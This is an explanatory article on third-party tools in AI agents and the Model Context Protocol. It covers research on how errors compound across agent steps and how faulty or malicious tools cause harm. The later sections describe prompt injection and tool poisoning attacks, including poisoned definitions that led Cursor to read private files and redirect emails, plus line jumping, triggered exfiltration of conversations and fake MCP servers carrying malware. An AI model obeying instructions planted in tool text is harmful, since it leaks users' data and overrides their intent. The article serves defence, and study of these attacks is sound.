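# Third-Party Tools in AI Agents: How Errors Spread and How to Guard Against Faulty or Malicious Tools

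## How AI agents use tools written by others

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it finishes the task. Most of these actions are calls to tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, decides which tools it gets, and many of them come from developers the operator does not know. A third-party tool is one that somebody other than the operator wrote or runs.

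Software companies have built on outsiders' code for decades, but an AI agent also depends on text from outsiders, because the model reads a tool's description before using it and the tool's output before deciding what to do next. A careless sentence in a description or a wrong number in an output can therefore change a payment that the operator's own software makes.

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found very limited work on how developers could assure that the abilities they give an agent are safe. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) has since measured one part of the problem by testing two models in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios, both as plain chatbots and as agents with tools. The models broke no rules as chatbots, but their violation rate reached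 85% when they had tools, although the prompts and rules were identical. That is the worst rate in one artificial setting, but it is a reason not to assume that a model will act carefully because it answers carefully.

### The agent loop

For example, a company might receive invoices in several currencies and pay them in US dollars, using an AI agent with three tools. The company's programmers wrote the invoice reader and the payment tool, and an outside developer wrote the currency converter. If an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice for 2,000 euros when one euro costs 1.10 dollars, the correct payment is 2,200 dollars.

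1. The application that contains the model puts the three tool definitions into the context, which is all the text the model can see when it chooses its next action. A tool definition consists of a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of parameters. The converter's parameters are an amount, a source currency and a target currency.
2. The employee's request joins the definitions in the context, and the model writes a call: the name of the invoice reader, with the invoice's file name as the argument. The call is only text. The model runs nothing itself.
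3. The application picks up the call and runs the tool, or passes the call to another computer that does.
4. The application adds the tool result to the context. It now contains the supplier's name, an account number and the sum of 2,000 euros.
5. The model chooses again with this result in view. It calls the converter, receives 2,200 dollars, calls the payment tool with that amount and the account number, and ends with a short message to the employee.

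Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, put the loop into symbols. At step t the model picks an action aₜ on the basis of the history hₜ and of any notes it keeps in memory. If the action is a tool call, running it produces feedback fₜ and may change the state of the outside world, which then yields a new observation oₜ₊₁. The next history is the old one with these items added at the end:

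hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, fₜ, oₜ₊₁)

The trajectory is the full record of actions and feedback up to the final answer. Each step adds to the history, so a figure that a tool returned at the second step is still among the model's inputs at the ninth, unless a program shortens the record. The formula for the history does not directly include the state of the world. The invoice agent, for example, gets the exchange rate only through the converter, whose code it cannot see.

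### The Model Context Protocol

Developers once had to write a separate connector for each combination of AI application and data source. The AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024 to replace those connectors with one open standard (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, which published ready-made connections to Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other systems on the same day. The maintainers compare MCP on its home page to a USB-C port, one plug that fits many devices. Claude, ChatGPT and the code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor support it.

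*Architecture* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, divides the work among three parts. The host is the application that contains the model, in this case the invoice agent's program. It keeps the conversation, enforces security policy and obtains the user's consent. A server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's machine or on the internet. The host contains clients, each of which connects it to exactly one server.

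When a client sends the request `tools/list`, the server replies with its tool definitions. When the model wants to use a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. Under this design, no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The converter receives "2,000, EUR, USD" and does not need to see the invoice. This separation does not apply to what servers return. The converter's output goes into the same context as the invoice and the definition of the payment tool, and the model reads all of it together.

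Separating the messages doesn't confine the server's code either. A server on the user's own machine "runs with your user account permissions", according to documentation quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). If an accountant installs the converter on a laptop and nothing else restricts it, the converter's code can open any file the accountant can.

The current revision of the specification is dated 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts it as the fifth. The main change is that MCP is now stateless, so each request carries its own protocol version and list of capabilities, and servers no longer keep sessions open. A server that must remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model has to include in later calls. The revision also tightens authorization. The release announcement (Model Context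 Protocol, 2026) puts downloads of the project's main software kits at close to half a billion a month, which is a better measure of developer activity than of the number of users.

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 2,500 contributors since MCP's launch. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) describes a plan for two releases a year, so operators can expect the rules to keep changing.

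### What the protocol leaves to implementers

In the overview on the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) site, the maintainers write that tools "represent arbitrary code execution", meaning that connecting a tool lets its developer's program run, whatever it does. They say that users should understand and consent to what happens with their data, that hosts should obtain consent before any tool call, and that nobody should rely on a tool's description of its own behaviour unless it comes from a trusted server. MCP cannot itself enforce these principles, so the maintainers leave implementers to build the consent screens, access controls and data protection. The Model Context Protocol (2024) project gave a similar warning about data access and code execution in the first specification, published at launch.

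The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes the form of messages but cannot ensure that they are true. For example, developers can attach a hint that marks a tool as read-only, but the protocol does not prevent them from attaching it to a tool that deletes files. When contributors first discussed these hints, Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust. According to the MCP maintainers' blog, the compromise was to require clients to distrust the hints by default and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

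The Model Context Protocol places its firmest duties on the tool's developer, whose compliance the operator can rarely observe, and gives the operator's side mostly recommendations. In specifications of this kind, MUST in capitals marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. Under *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, servers MUST check their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean their outputs. Clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the arguments before sending them, check results before the model sees them, set time limits and keep a log. Even the overview's rule that hosts must obtain consent before every call uses a lower-case "must", which is not binding under the specification's own convention.

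Two applications can therefore both conform to MCP even if one asks before every payment and the other never does. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) lists three questions that the protocol does not address: whether a host should connect to a given server, how sensitive the data on that connection may be, and which of the server's tools the agent may use. The host accepts the server's identity and list of tools without verification, apart from whatever a remote server's security certificate proves.

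According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), the frameworks developers use to build agents copy tool descriptions, parameter descriptions and tool results into the context word for word, without validation. To address this, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a report from the US National Security Agency, calls for careful coding and good validation tools from implementers, and for clearer specifications in the protocol.

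### Loud failure, quiet failure and prompt injection

A loud failure is a tool failure that comes with an explicit error message. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two ways to report one. If a request is malformed or names a tool that does not exist, the server returns a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix. If the tool itself fails, for instance because a date has the wrong format or an outside service is down, the tool result carries the flag `isError: true` and an explanation. The MCP specification recommends that clients pass this explanation to the model, which can then correct the call and try again. For example, if a currency converter rejects "EURO" with a message that the currency code must have three letters, the agent will probably recover at the next step.

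A quiet failure is a tool result that is well formed but wrong, with no error message. Suppose the converter's developer mistakenly wrote the program to divide by the exchange rate instead of multiplying. For 2,000 euros, it returns 1,818.18 dollars and the flag `isError: false`. The agent then underpays the supplier by 381.82 dollars, even though each step after the conversion is reasonable given the text in its context. The flag doesn't reveal the mistake because the faulty program sets it, and reports only problems that its developer foresaw. MCP also lets developers publish an output schema, a formal description of the expected result that the client can use to check each response. The wrong amount passes that check too, because the schema only requires the field to contain a number.

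Tool results can contain unwanted instructions as well as wrong data. Prompt injection is text from an outside source that the model treats as an instruction. *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to override an agent's original instructions to manipulate its output or behaviour. It works because language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page, an email or a calendar entry, as the Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge.

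A tool can deliver a prompt injection to an agent even when it works as its developer intended. If a fraudulent supplier hides a line in an invoice that tells the agent which account to pay, the invoice reader will pass that line on. When the prompt injection is in a tool's definition, researchers call it "tool poisoning".

### Honest, flawed, malicious and hijacked tools

The converter may cause harm for any of four reasons. The simplest is that its developer meant well, but the exchange-rate service is down or the code contains a mistake like the one above.

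A tool written in good faith can also have a security flaw, which does no damage until somebody exploits it. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that the servers behind tools have the same kinds of weaknesses as other code, such as careless handling of passwords and command injection, in which input that should count only as data runs as a command. Tools from reputable sources can have flaws too. A draft on the site of the IETF, which develops internet standards, cites public reports of a flaw in a web-fetching server from MCP's own collection. The flaw, a server-side request forgery, lets an outsider make the server send requests to addresses that the outsider could not reach directly. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, reports several critical vulnerabilities across MCP and agent deployments, as well as data leaks.

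Some tools are malicious from the start. A thief might publish a currency converter that works well, so that people will install it, but also copies every amount it receives. A good tool can also become malicious later, if an attacker steals the developer's password or buys the project and changes how the next version behaves. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change over time, so a new definition can reach the agent without any action by the operator.

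The model cannot distinguish these situations from the tool result alone, because the result might be "1,818.18 dollars" in any of them. The operator's remedy depends on which situation it is. Retrying may get past an outage but does not stop a thief, and even a thorough inspection cannot find a change that an attacker makes afterward.

The operator answers for the outcome in every case. The supplier who received 381.82 dollars too little will write to the company that owed the money, and has probably never heard of the converter's developer. The company chose the model and connected the tools, but it wrote neither the description that led the model to the converter nor the code that produced the amount. *MCPShield* (2026) describes this shift in terms of trust, since tool descriptions and results both come from outside the agent developer's control once third-party servers supply the tools.

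## How one wrong tool result affects later steps

Error propagation happens when one wrong step causes errors in later steps that depend on it. If a faulty currency converter makes the invoice agent underpay a supplier, the error may affect only that payment, or it may spread to the accounts, the agent's notes and the next invoice. Before connecting a tool, an operator needs at least a rough idea of which later steps its mistakes could affect.

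### Multiplying the success rates of steps

The simplest estimate assumes that each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p and that any failure ruins the task, so the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. Under these assumptions, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). At 98% per step, it will finish a 15-step task about 74% of the time.

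Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task that an agent can complete with a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50%, an agent that is right on 99% of steps can manage about 69 steps, and one that is right on 99.9% can manage about 693. Small gains in reliability per step can therefore greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake, and Sinha and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

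For outside tools, the weakest assumption behind pⁿ is that errors are independent. Suppose a currency converter is right 99% of the time and an agent uses it for 50 invoices a day. If the errors occur at random, about 39% of days will include a wrong payment, usually only one. If the converter instead works perfectly for 99 days and fails throughout the hundredth, only 1% of days will include wrong payments, but all 50 payments on those days will be wrong. Both cases average half a wrong payment per day. A coding mistake, such as dividing by the exchange rate instead of multiplying, causes errors that occur together, as in the second case, and pⁿ does not account for this.

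The formula is too pessimistic in another way, because many errors do no lasting harm. *TRAIL* (2025), a benchmark of 148 annotated agent traces, contains 841 errors, or 5.68 per trace. If every error were fatal, only the first in each trace would matter. *Aegis* (2025), an analysis of 142 failed traces, records the first subtask that failed and leaves out errors that the agent corrected without affecting the outcome, such as a mistyped command. pⁿ is useful only if p is the share of steps without a harmful, uncorrected error, which is harder to measure than the share without any error.

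### Half-lives and hazard rates

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to measured results. The research organisation METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly technical ones, and compared their success with the time a human needs for each task. Ord found that the results roughly fit a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failure for each minute of human working time. Each agent then has a half-life h, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. For a task that takes a human t minutes, the probability of success is:

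S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one day's work will succeed a quarter of the time on two days' work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data, had a half-life of 59 minutes, meaning it succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human 59 minutes. The same rule predicts an 80% success rate on tasks of about 19 minutes, while METR's own estimate was 15 minutes. For 99% success, the tasks would have to take a human less than a minute.

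Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. Human success fell more slowly as tasks got longer. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failure at every moment, their success rate would have dropped to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

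By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. Drawing on a new analysis of METR's data, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. The analysis used the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/c)ᵏ), where c sets the time scale. The hazard rises during the task if k is above 1, stays constant if k is 1, and falls if k is below 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

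*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that the curve cannot support this conclusion, because it mixes easy and hard tasks. If half of all tasks had a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 100 minutes, the average success rate would fall to 72% in the first 10 minutes, but would take 100 minutes to fall from 25% at minute 100 to 12.5% at minute 200. The hazard seems to decline because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by minute 100, although no task became safer while the agent was working on it. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

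Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao compared how often one run succeeds with how often two runs both succeed, and found no model for which METR's data showed a declining hazard at the 95% confidence level. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard, as would be expected if errors compounded. That result depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In the newer release, the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only tasks with times from human test runs. A hazard may also rise because difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs.

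The half-life is useful for tasks that an agent completes about half the time, but it is a poor guide to high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the task length for 99% success at a twentieth of what METR's own curve gives, and that the data do not favour either curve. These figures also combine every cause of failure, so an operator cannot use them to predict the effect of one bad tool.

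### Self-conditioning

To find out whether mistakes make further mistakes more likely, Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running sum. They scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous sum correctly, so an error carried over from an earlier turn did not count as a new mistake.

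Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, whereas pⁿ assumes it stays constant.

A longer context could have caused the decline by itself, so Sinha and colleagues edited the model's earlier answers, making them all correct in some runs and a chosen share of them wrong in others. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of errors contains more errors.

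They tried several remedies:

- **Larger models** handled length better. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean, but wrong answers in the record still lowered their accuracy.
- **Thinking modes**, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers.
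- **Prompts to check earlier work** had mixed results. They helped Gemma3 models at first, but the checking filled up the context and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.
- **A shorter context**, containing only the most recent turns, let a Gemma3 model continue correctly for longer. It works here because the latest sum is all the model needs from the past.

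Self-conditioning may therefore be a smaller risk for operators who use thinking models than the first results suggest. The inserted errors were also in the model's own answers, not in tool results, so the experiment does not establish that a wrong number from a converter would cause an agent to make more mistakes in its other work. Even without that effect, a wrong number can do damage if the agent keeps using it.

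### Wrong values that persist

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) followed up with a task closer to bookkeeping. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records. If a record's code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate. Otherwise, it had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and copy some text. Serval scored each ability separately over 20 runs and repeated the experiment on a second machine.

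The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps, but errors in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Part of the increase came from the distance between the two copies. After step 200, the model missed 20 of 80 duplicates whose first copy was 150 steps back, but only 4 of 100 when it was 5 or 40 steps back. The model also reported new records as duplicates once before step 200 and 39 times after it. In accounts payable, missing a duplicate could mean paying an invoice twice, and reporting a new invoice as a duplicate could leave it unpaid.

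Serval then added 10 to one counter value in the model's own record. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and never returned to the right one. A corrupted value can thus persist indefinitely even when the model processes the rest of the record correctly. When a program inserted the last valid count before every message, the model returned to the correct value in all 20 runs, typically after one step.

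Extra context did not always help, though. A block of irrelevant text before each step made the counter fail in all 20 runs. So did a list of the codes already seen, although the list partly helped it recognize duplicates. Keeping only the last few turns would limit the influence of old mistakes, but it would also drop the invoice that the agent paid 150 steps ago. An exact list of paid invoices therefore belongs in a database that a program can search, which keeps old records without adding them all to the context.

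### A limit on accumulated distortion

A theoretical result seems more reassuring. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, proved that under certain conditions errors in a chain of tool calls add up at most linearly and do not snowball. They give the response at each step t a distortion score Δₜ between 0 (faithful) and 1 (as distorted as possible). The score combines two measurements, one of how many facts match the correct set and one of how close the text is in meaning. The total over T calls is:

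D(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

The main condition is that the influence of each response on later steps fades. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the share of influence that survives from one step to the next. B is the largest number of later queries that one response can directly affect. The theorem requires βB < 1. It also requires that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the responses, with a number α, from 0 to 1, for their sensitivity. The proof treats the expected final total as a running forecast and shows that no single response can move it by more than 1 + C, where C = α/(1 − βB). It follows that, with probability at least 1 − η,

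D(T) ≤ E[D(T)] + (1 + C) · √(2T · ln(1/η))

E[D(T)] is the average total, and the second term is the margin for worse-than-average runs. The margin grows with the square root of T, so it becomes small relative to the total in long chains.

Total distortion can grow no faster than linearly because each call scores at most 1, so the total over T calls cannot exceed T. The theorem adds a margin, but it is too wide to help with short tasks. In the experiments, the average distortion was about 0.5 per call, or 5 over ten calls. At 95% confidence, the margin for ten calls is at least 7.7, which puts the limit above 12 when the highest possible total is 10. With α = 1, β = 0.7 and B = 1, the formula gives a limit below T only after about 450 calls.

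Fan and colleagues tested the theory on three small models, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The totals grew linearly and stayed within the predicted margins. Even at β = 0.98, over 60 calls, the total did not grow exponentially. Distortion fell by about 80% when the score depended only on similarity of meaning, but that change in scoring did not make the answers more accurate. A payment, for example, requires the exact figure. The agents in these tests also retrieved information from stored datasets. Fan, Tan and colleagues, in *Provably Reliable Tool-Using LLM Agents*, list live tools, failing services and changing conditions as future work.

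Ordinary office work can easily break this condition. If an agent looks up an exchange rate once and uses it for 40 payments, B is 40, so β must be below 0.025 to satisfy the condition. A rate saved in the agent's notes does not fade at all, and neither did Serval's corrupted counter. As βB approaches 1, the margin becomes very wide, and at 1 or above the theorem gives no guarantee. The errors may still stay bounded in that case, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

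Fan and colleagues recommend regularly returning to a trusted source, or re-grounding, so that a wrong result doesn't influence later steps for long. In their experiments, re-grounding about every nine steps was enough. The source has to be independent of the fault, since calling the same broken converter again will return the same wrong amount.

The theorem does not contradict the finding on self-conditioning, because an agent's per-step distortion could rise from 0.1 to 0.9 over a task and the total would still be below T. A distortion score also does not measure financial loss, since a misplaced decimal point counts for at most 1 whether the invoice is for 20 euros or 2 million.

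### What recorded failures show

Failures in more varied tasks also involve agents losing track of what has already gone wrong. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) analysed around 10,000 trajectories from seven models on four benchmarks and sorted failures into three groups: faults in planning and acting, in monitoring progress, and in judging the outcome. Some patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families. Monitoring failures are especially relevant to outside tools, because an agent that does not track the state of its task is unlikely to stop an error that came from a tool.

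Kunlun Zhu and colleagues published a set of annotated failures with *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (2025). Sinha and colleagues searched these for signs of self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating a mistake or misjudging its progress based on its own earlier output. They estimate that such signs appear in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The figures are rough because the researchers classified the cases by hand and the correctness of a given step is often debatable.

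Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, looked specifically at the parameters that models fill in when they call tools. They found five types of failure:

- **Missing information:** the model leaves out a parameter that the task needs.
- **Redundant information:** it adds a restriction that the user did not ask for.
- **Hallucinated name:** it invents a parameter that the tool does not have.
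- **Specification mismatch:** it supplies a value in the wrong format, such as "Australia" where the tool expects "AU".
- **Task deviation:** it supplies a valid value that does not fit the request, such as "US" for a question about Australia.

The researchers then altered the tool documentation, the user's request or the tool results in 15 ways and ran 9,000 tests on each of four models. When they removed the first parameter from the user's request, GPT-3.5-Turbo deviated from the task in 58% of tests, yet almost 98% of its tool calls ran without an error. Operators can easily log the rate of successful calls, but they can't tell much from it about whether the agent is doing the right thing.

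More than half of the failed tests contained several types of failure. Most of the links between types led to task deviation (72% of those from redundant information and 57% of those from missing information). The changes to tool results caused fewer parameter failures than the other alterations, but they affected labels, formatting and the form of ID codes, not figures such as prices or amounts. The study therefore does not measure the effect of a well-formatted result containing a wrong number. Breaking the format reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on whole tasks to 56%, compared with about 85% after each of the milder changes.

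The closest experiment to that situation is in *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers cut off records of agents at work partway and added one faulty call at the end. The call used the wrong tool, an empty parameter, a wrong parameter name or a wrong value. Nine models continued from there, and the researchers compared how many tasks they completed with and without the mistake. The table gives the drop in percentage points for four of the models.

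| Model | Wrong tool | Empty parameter | Wrong parameter name | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 8.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| InternLM2.5, 20B | 4.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 20.3 |

The larger Qwen2.5 model recovered almost completely from a wrong tool or an empty parameter but lost 13 points when a parameter value was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version lost 13.6 points, so a model ten times larger was hardly better at recovering from a wrong value. The researchers attribute the difference between error types to reasoning, which improved less with model size than the ability to follow a format did. Another likely reason is that a wrong parameter name usually produces an error message, while a tool will accept a wrong value and return a result for the wrong query. The researchers observed that agents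 tended to treat that result as correct and continue.

GPT-4o lost only 2.4 points to wrong values, so a capable model can often recover. All nine models are now old, and the exact figures should not be applied to current ones. The contrast between obvious mistakes and ones that are hard to notice fits what practitioners report. One developer surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) wrote that many failures involve output that "looks correct but is logically wrong".

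### From a wrong exchange rate to a wrong payment

The invoice agent can turn one such result into several losses without making another mistake of its own. Suppose that it keeps notes between tasks, and that the converter, which divides by the exchange rate of 1.10, has just made it pay 1,818.18 dollars for the 2,000-euro invoice, 381.82 too little. The error then spreads:

1. The agent marks the invoice as paid in full. Anyone who compares the payment with the converted amount will find that they match.
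2. To save a call next time, the agent works out a rate of 0.90909 dollars per euro from the result and writes it in its notes.
3. An invoice for 5,000 euros arrives the next day. The agent uses the saved rate and pays 4,545.45 dollars instead of 5,500.

The suppliers are now owed 1,336.37 dollars. Each step follows correctly from what the agent had in its context, so raising the model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would not have changed the outcome. A thinking mode would help only if the model compared the rate with something else it knew, and a retry would return the same figure.

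Even if the converter's developer fixes the code that night, the agent will keep underpaying until somebody deletes the note. By the time anyone complains, the cause may be many steps back. *Error Trace Regression*, a method for finding the step where a run went wrong, is motivated by the same problem: an error at step 3 can corrupt the next fifty steps before anything visibly fails.

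## How faulty and malicious tools cause harm

The currency converter in the invoice example caused harm by returning a wrong result. A tool can also cause harm before it returns anything, sometimes without the agent ever calling it. Its code runs on someone's computer, its definition is in the model's context, and it receives whatever data the agent sends. Each of these creates a different risk, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the others.

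### Malicious and flawed code

A local MCP server runs with the user's permissions, so an attacker who disguises malware as a server only has to deceive the person who installs it. The attack does not involve the model and can cause damage before the agent loop begins.

On 26 November 2026, the security firm Apiiro described two malicious MCP servers on GitHub that were disguised as helpers for customers of the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), the malicious code started as soon as an agent such as Claude or Cursor launched the server. In Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine, the server downloaded its hidden payload after about 18 seconds. The malware was running before the agent's first tool call, so an approval prompt for tool calls would not have stopped it.

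Part of the malware watched the clipboard and replaced any crypto address the user copied with one of 23 addresses belonging to the attackers. Those addresses have received about $49,900 since February. Victims of the fake servers may have lost a different amount, because the attackers also ran other lures. Apiiro did not report the number of victims.

The attackers reached users by manipulating GitHub's search. One of their projects came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might plausibly run. People judge unfamiliar projects partly by popularity and recent activity, and the attackers faked both. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the projects, 1,222 looked like part of a batch of fake ones, and a bot had written nearly all the code changes. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports that the operation had 36 live projects, mostly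 other lures such as trading bots, and that GitHub had removed 17 by the day Apiiro published.

A malicious package can cause harm during installation, before any agent runs it. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a package whose name imitates that of the official GitHub server. When installed, it sends the computer's name and the current folder to an outside address. In another case, attackers copied a genuine server for data from Oura health-tracking rings and added malware. The security firm Straiker found that they first created fake developer accounts to make the copy look credible, then listed it in public registries next to genuine servers.

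An agent that looks for its own tools can fall for the same tricks as a person. Island's *Agentbaiting* describes a campaign of roughly 7,600 malicious GitHub projects, some posing as MCP servers or as skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent a new task. When Island tested Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT, all three brought up malicious projects from the campaign without being given a link.

A server with a security flaw can expose its users even if its operator is honest. The German web host Mittwald offered an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an attacker found a flaw in the server, read customers' session tokens (the codes that keep a user logged in), and then compromised 56 customer projects. Restrictions on the customers' computers would not have protected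 them, because the flawed code was on Mittwald's side.

### Instructions in a tool's definition

Tool poisoning deceives the model when the application puts the tool definitions into the context, before the model has chosen any action.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April, gave the first public demonstration of this attack. The researchers connected the code editor Cursor to a server with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's definition also told the model to read private files on the user's computer and send their contents to the tool in an extra parameter, and the model did so. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog box did not show the full contents of that parameter, so the user approved what looked like simple addition.

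In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to both the malicious server and a trusted server that sent emails. The definition of the adding tool now contained a false rule about where emails had to go. Cursor sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The malicious tool did not have to run, because the trusted tool sent the emails. In the same way, a converter's definition could change the account number that the invoice agent gives to the company's own payment tool.

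Three weeks later, Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) named this "line jumping", because the attack happens before the security checks. The researchers used a poisoned definition to make several applications, including Claude Desktop, add a harmful command to ordinary commands. The added command opened the user's home folder to everyone with access to the machine.

Line jumping gets around two of MCP's protections. Users are supposed to consent before a tool runs, but they see no request for the malicious tool if the agent never calls it. Servers are also supposed to be isolated from each other, but the model reads the definition from one server and acts on it through another. The user may still see the altered command in an approval request for the trusted tool. Trail of Bits doubts that this helps much, because people often ask an assistant for help with things they do not know well,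 and many applications let users turn approval off.

### Instructions and false data in results

Instructions in a tool result reach the model only after the tool is called. By then, the agent may already have read confidential documents or be about to make a payment. False data, such as the converter's wrong amount, arrives at the same step. The model treats it as correct and passes it to the payment tool, which cannot check the figure.

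Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, argue that MCP blurs the usual line between security, which concerns attackers, and safety, which concerns accidents. In one of their examples, an attacker places a document in a company's knowledge base, and the model mistakenly concludes that it has permission to delete a database. The attack succeeds only because the model makes an error of judgement, so measures against attacks may also reduce accidents, and vice versa.

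Attacks written for tool results and attacks written for tool definitions are not interchangeable. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took attacks that other researchers had written for results and moved them into definitions. Against Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, the moved attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for definitions. Wang, Gao and colleagues suspect that a result has more influence because it is the newest text in the context. A model that resists one kind of attack in a test may therefore still fail against the other.

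### Copying data that passes through

A tool can deceive both the user and the model by secretly copying data, as the package postmark-mcp did with its users' emails. The model can't see the copying, which happens while the tool runs, and the rest of the task proceeds normally.

In principle, such a tool receives only what the agent sends it, but a poisoned definition can make the agent send more. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) demonstrated a definition that made the model forward the whole conversation once a chosen phrase appeared in it. An attacker could set the trigger to be text that looks like a password or a bank account number. The tool would then behave normally in most conversations, including when an employee tests it with harmless requests before approving it.

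### Descriptions that attract calls

A model chooses tools by relying on descriptions that developers write themselves. A developer can therefore get a tool called instead of a better one by exaggerating what it does, or by giving it nearly the same name as a trusted tool. Gaire and colleagues list such imitations among the threats to MCP.

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a crude attack on seven applications, using a logging tool whose description claimed priority over all other tools. Cursor called the logging tool before the others, which gave the tool a running record of the user's requests. Langflow sometimes followed the claim, and Claude Desktop called the tool only when asked. Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI and Claude Code ignored the claim.

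A malicious server can also attract calls by reusing the name of a legitimate tool. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, by Farooq Shaikh and Biagio Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace, includes 14 such attack scenarios. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks they tested, doesn't allow two tools to be registered under the same name, so these attacks failed there before reaching the model. This check doesn't examine the tools' descriptions, and a malicious tool with a slightly different name would pass it.

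Neither experiment covers the more ordinary case in which an agent chooses between two working tools and picks the one with the more flattering description. That choice could give the operator less accurate results or cost them money, and a security test would not recognise it as an attack.

### Attack success in MCPTox

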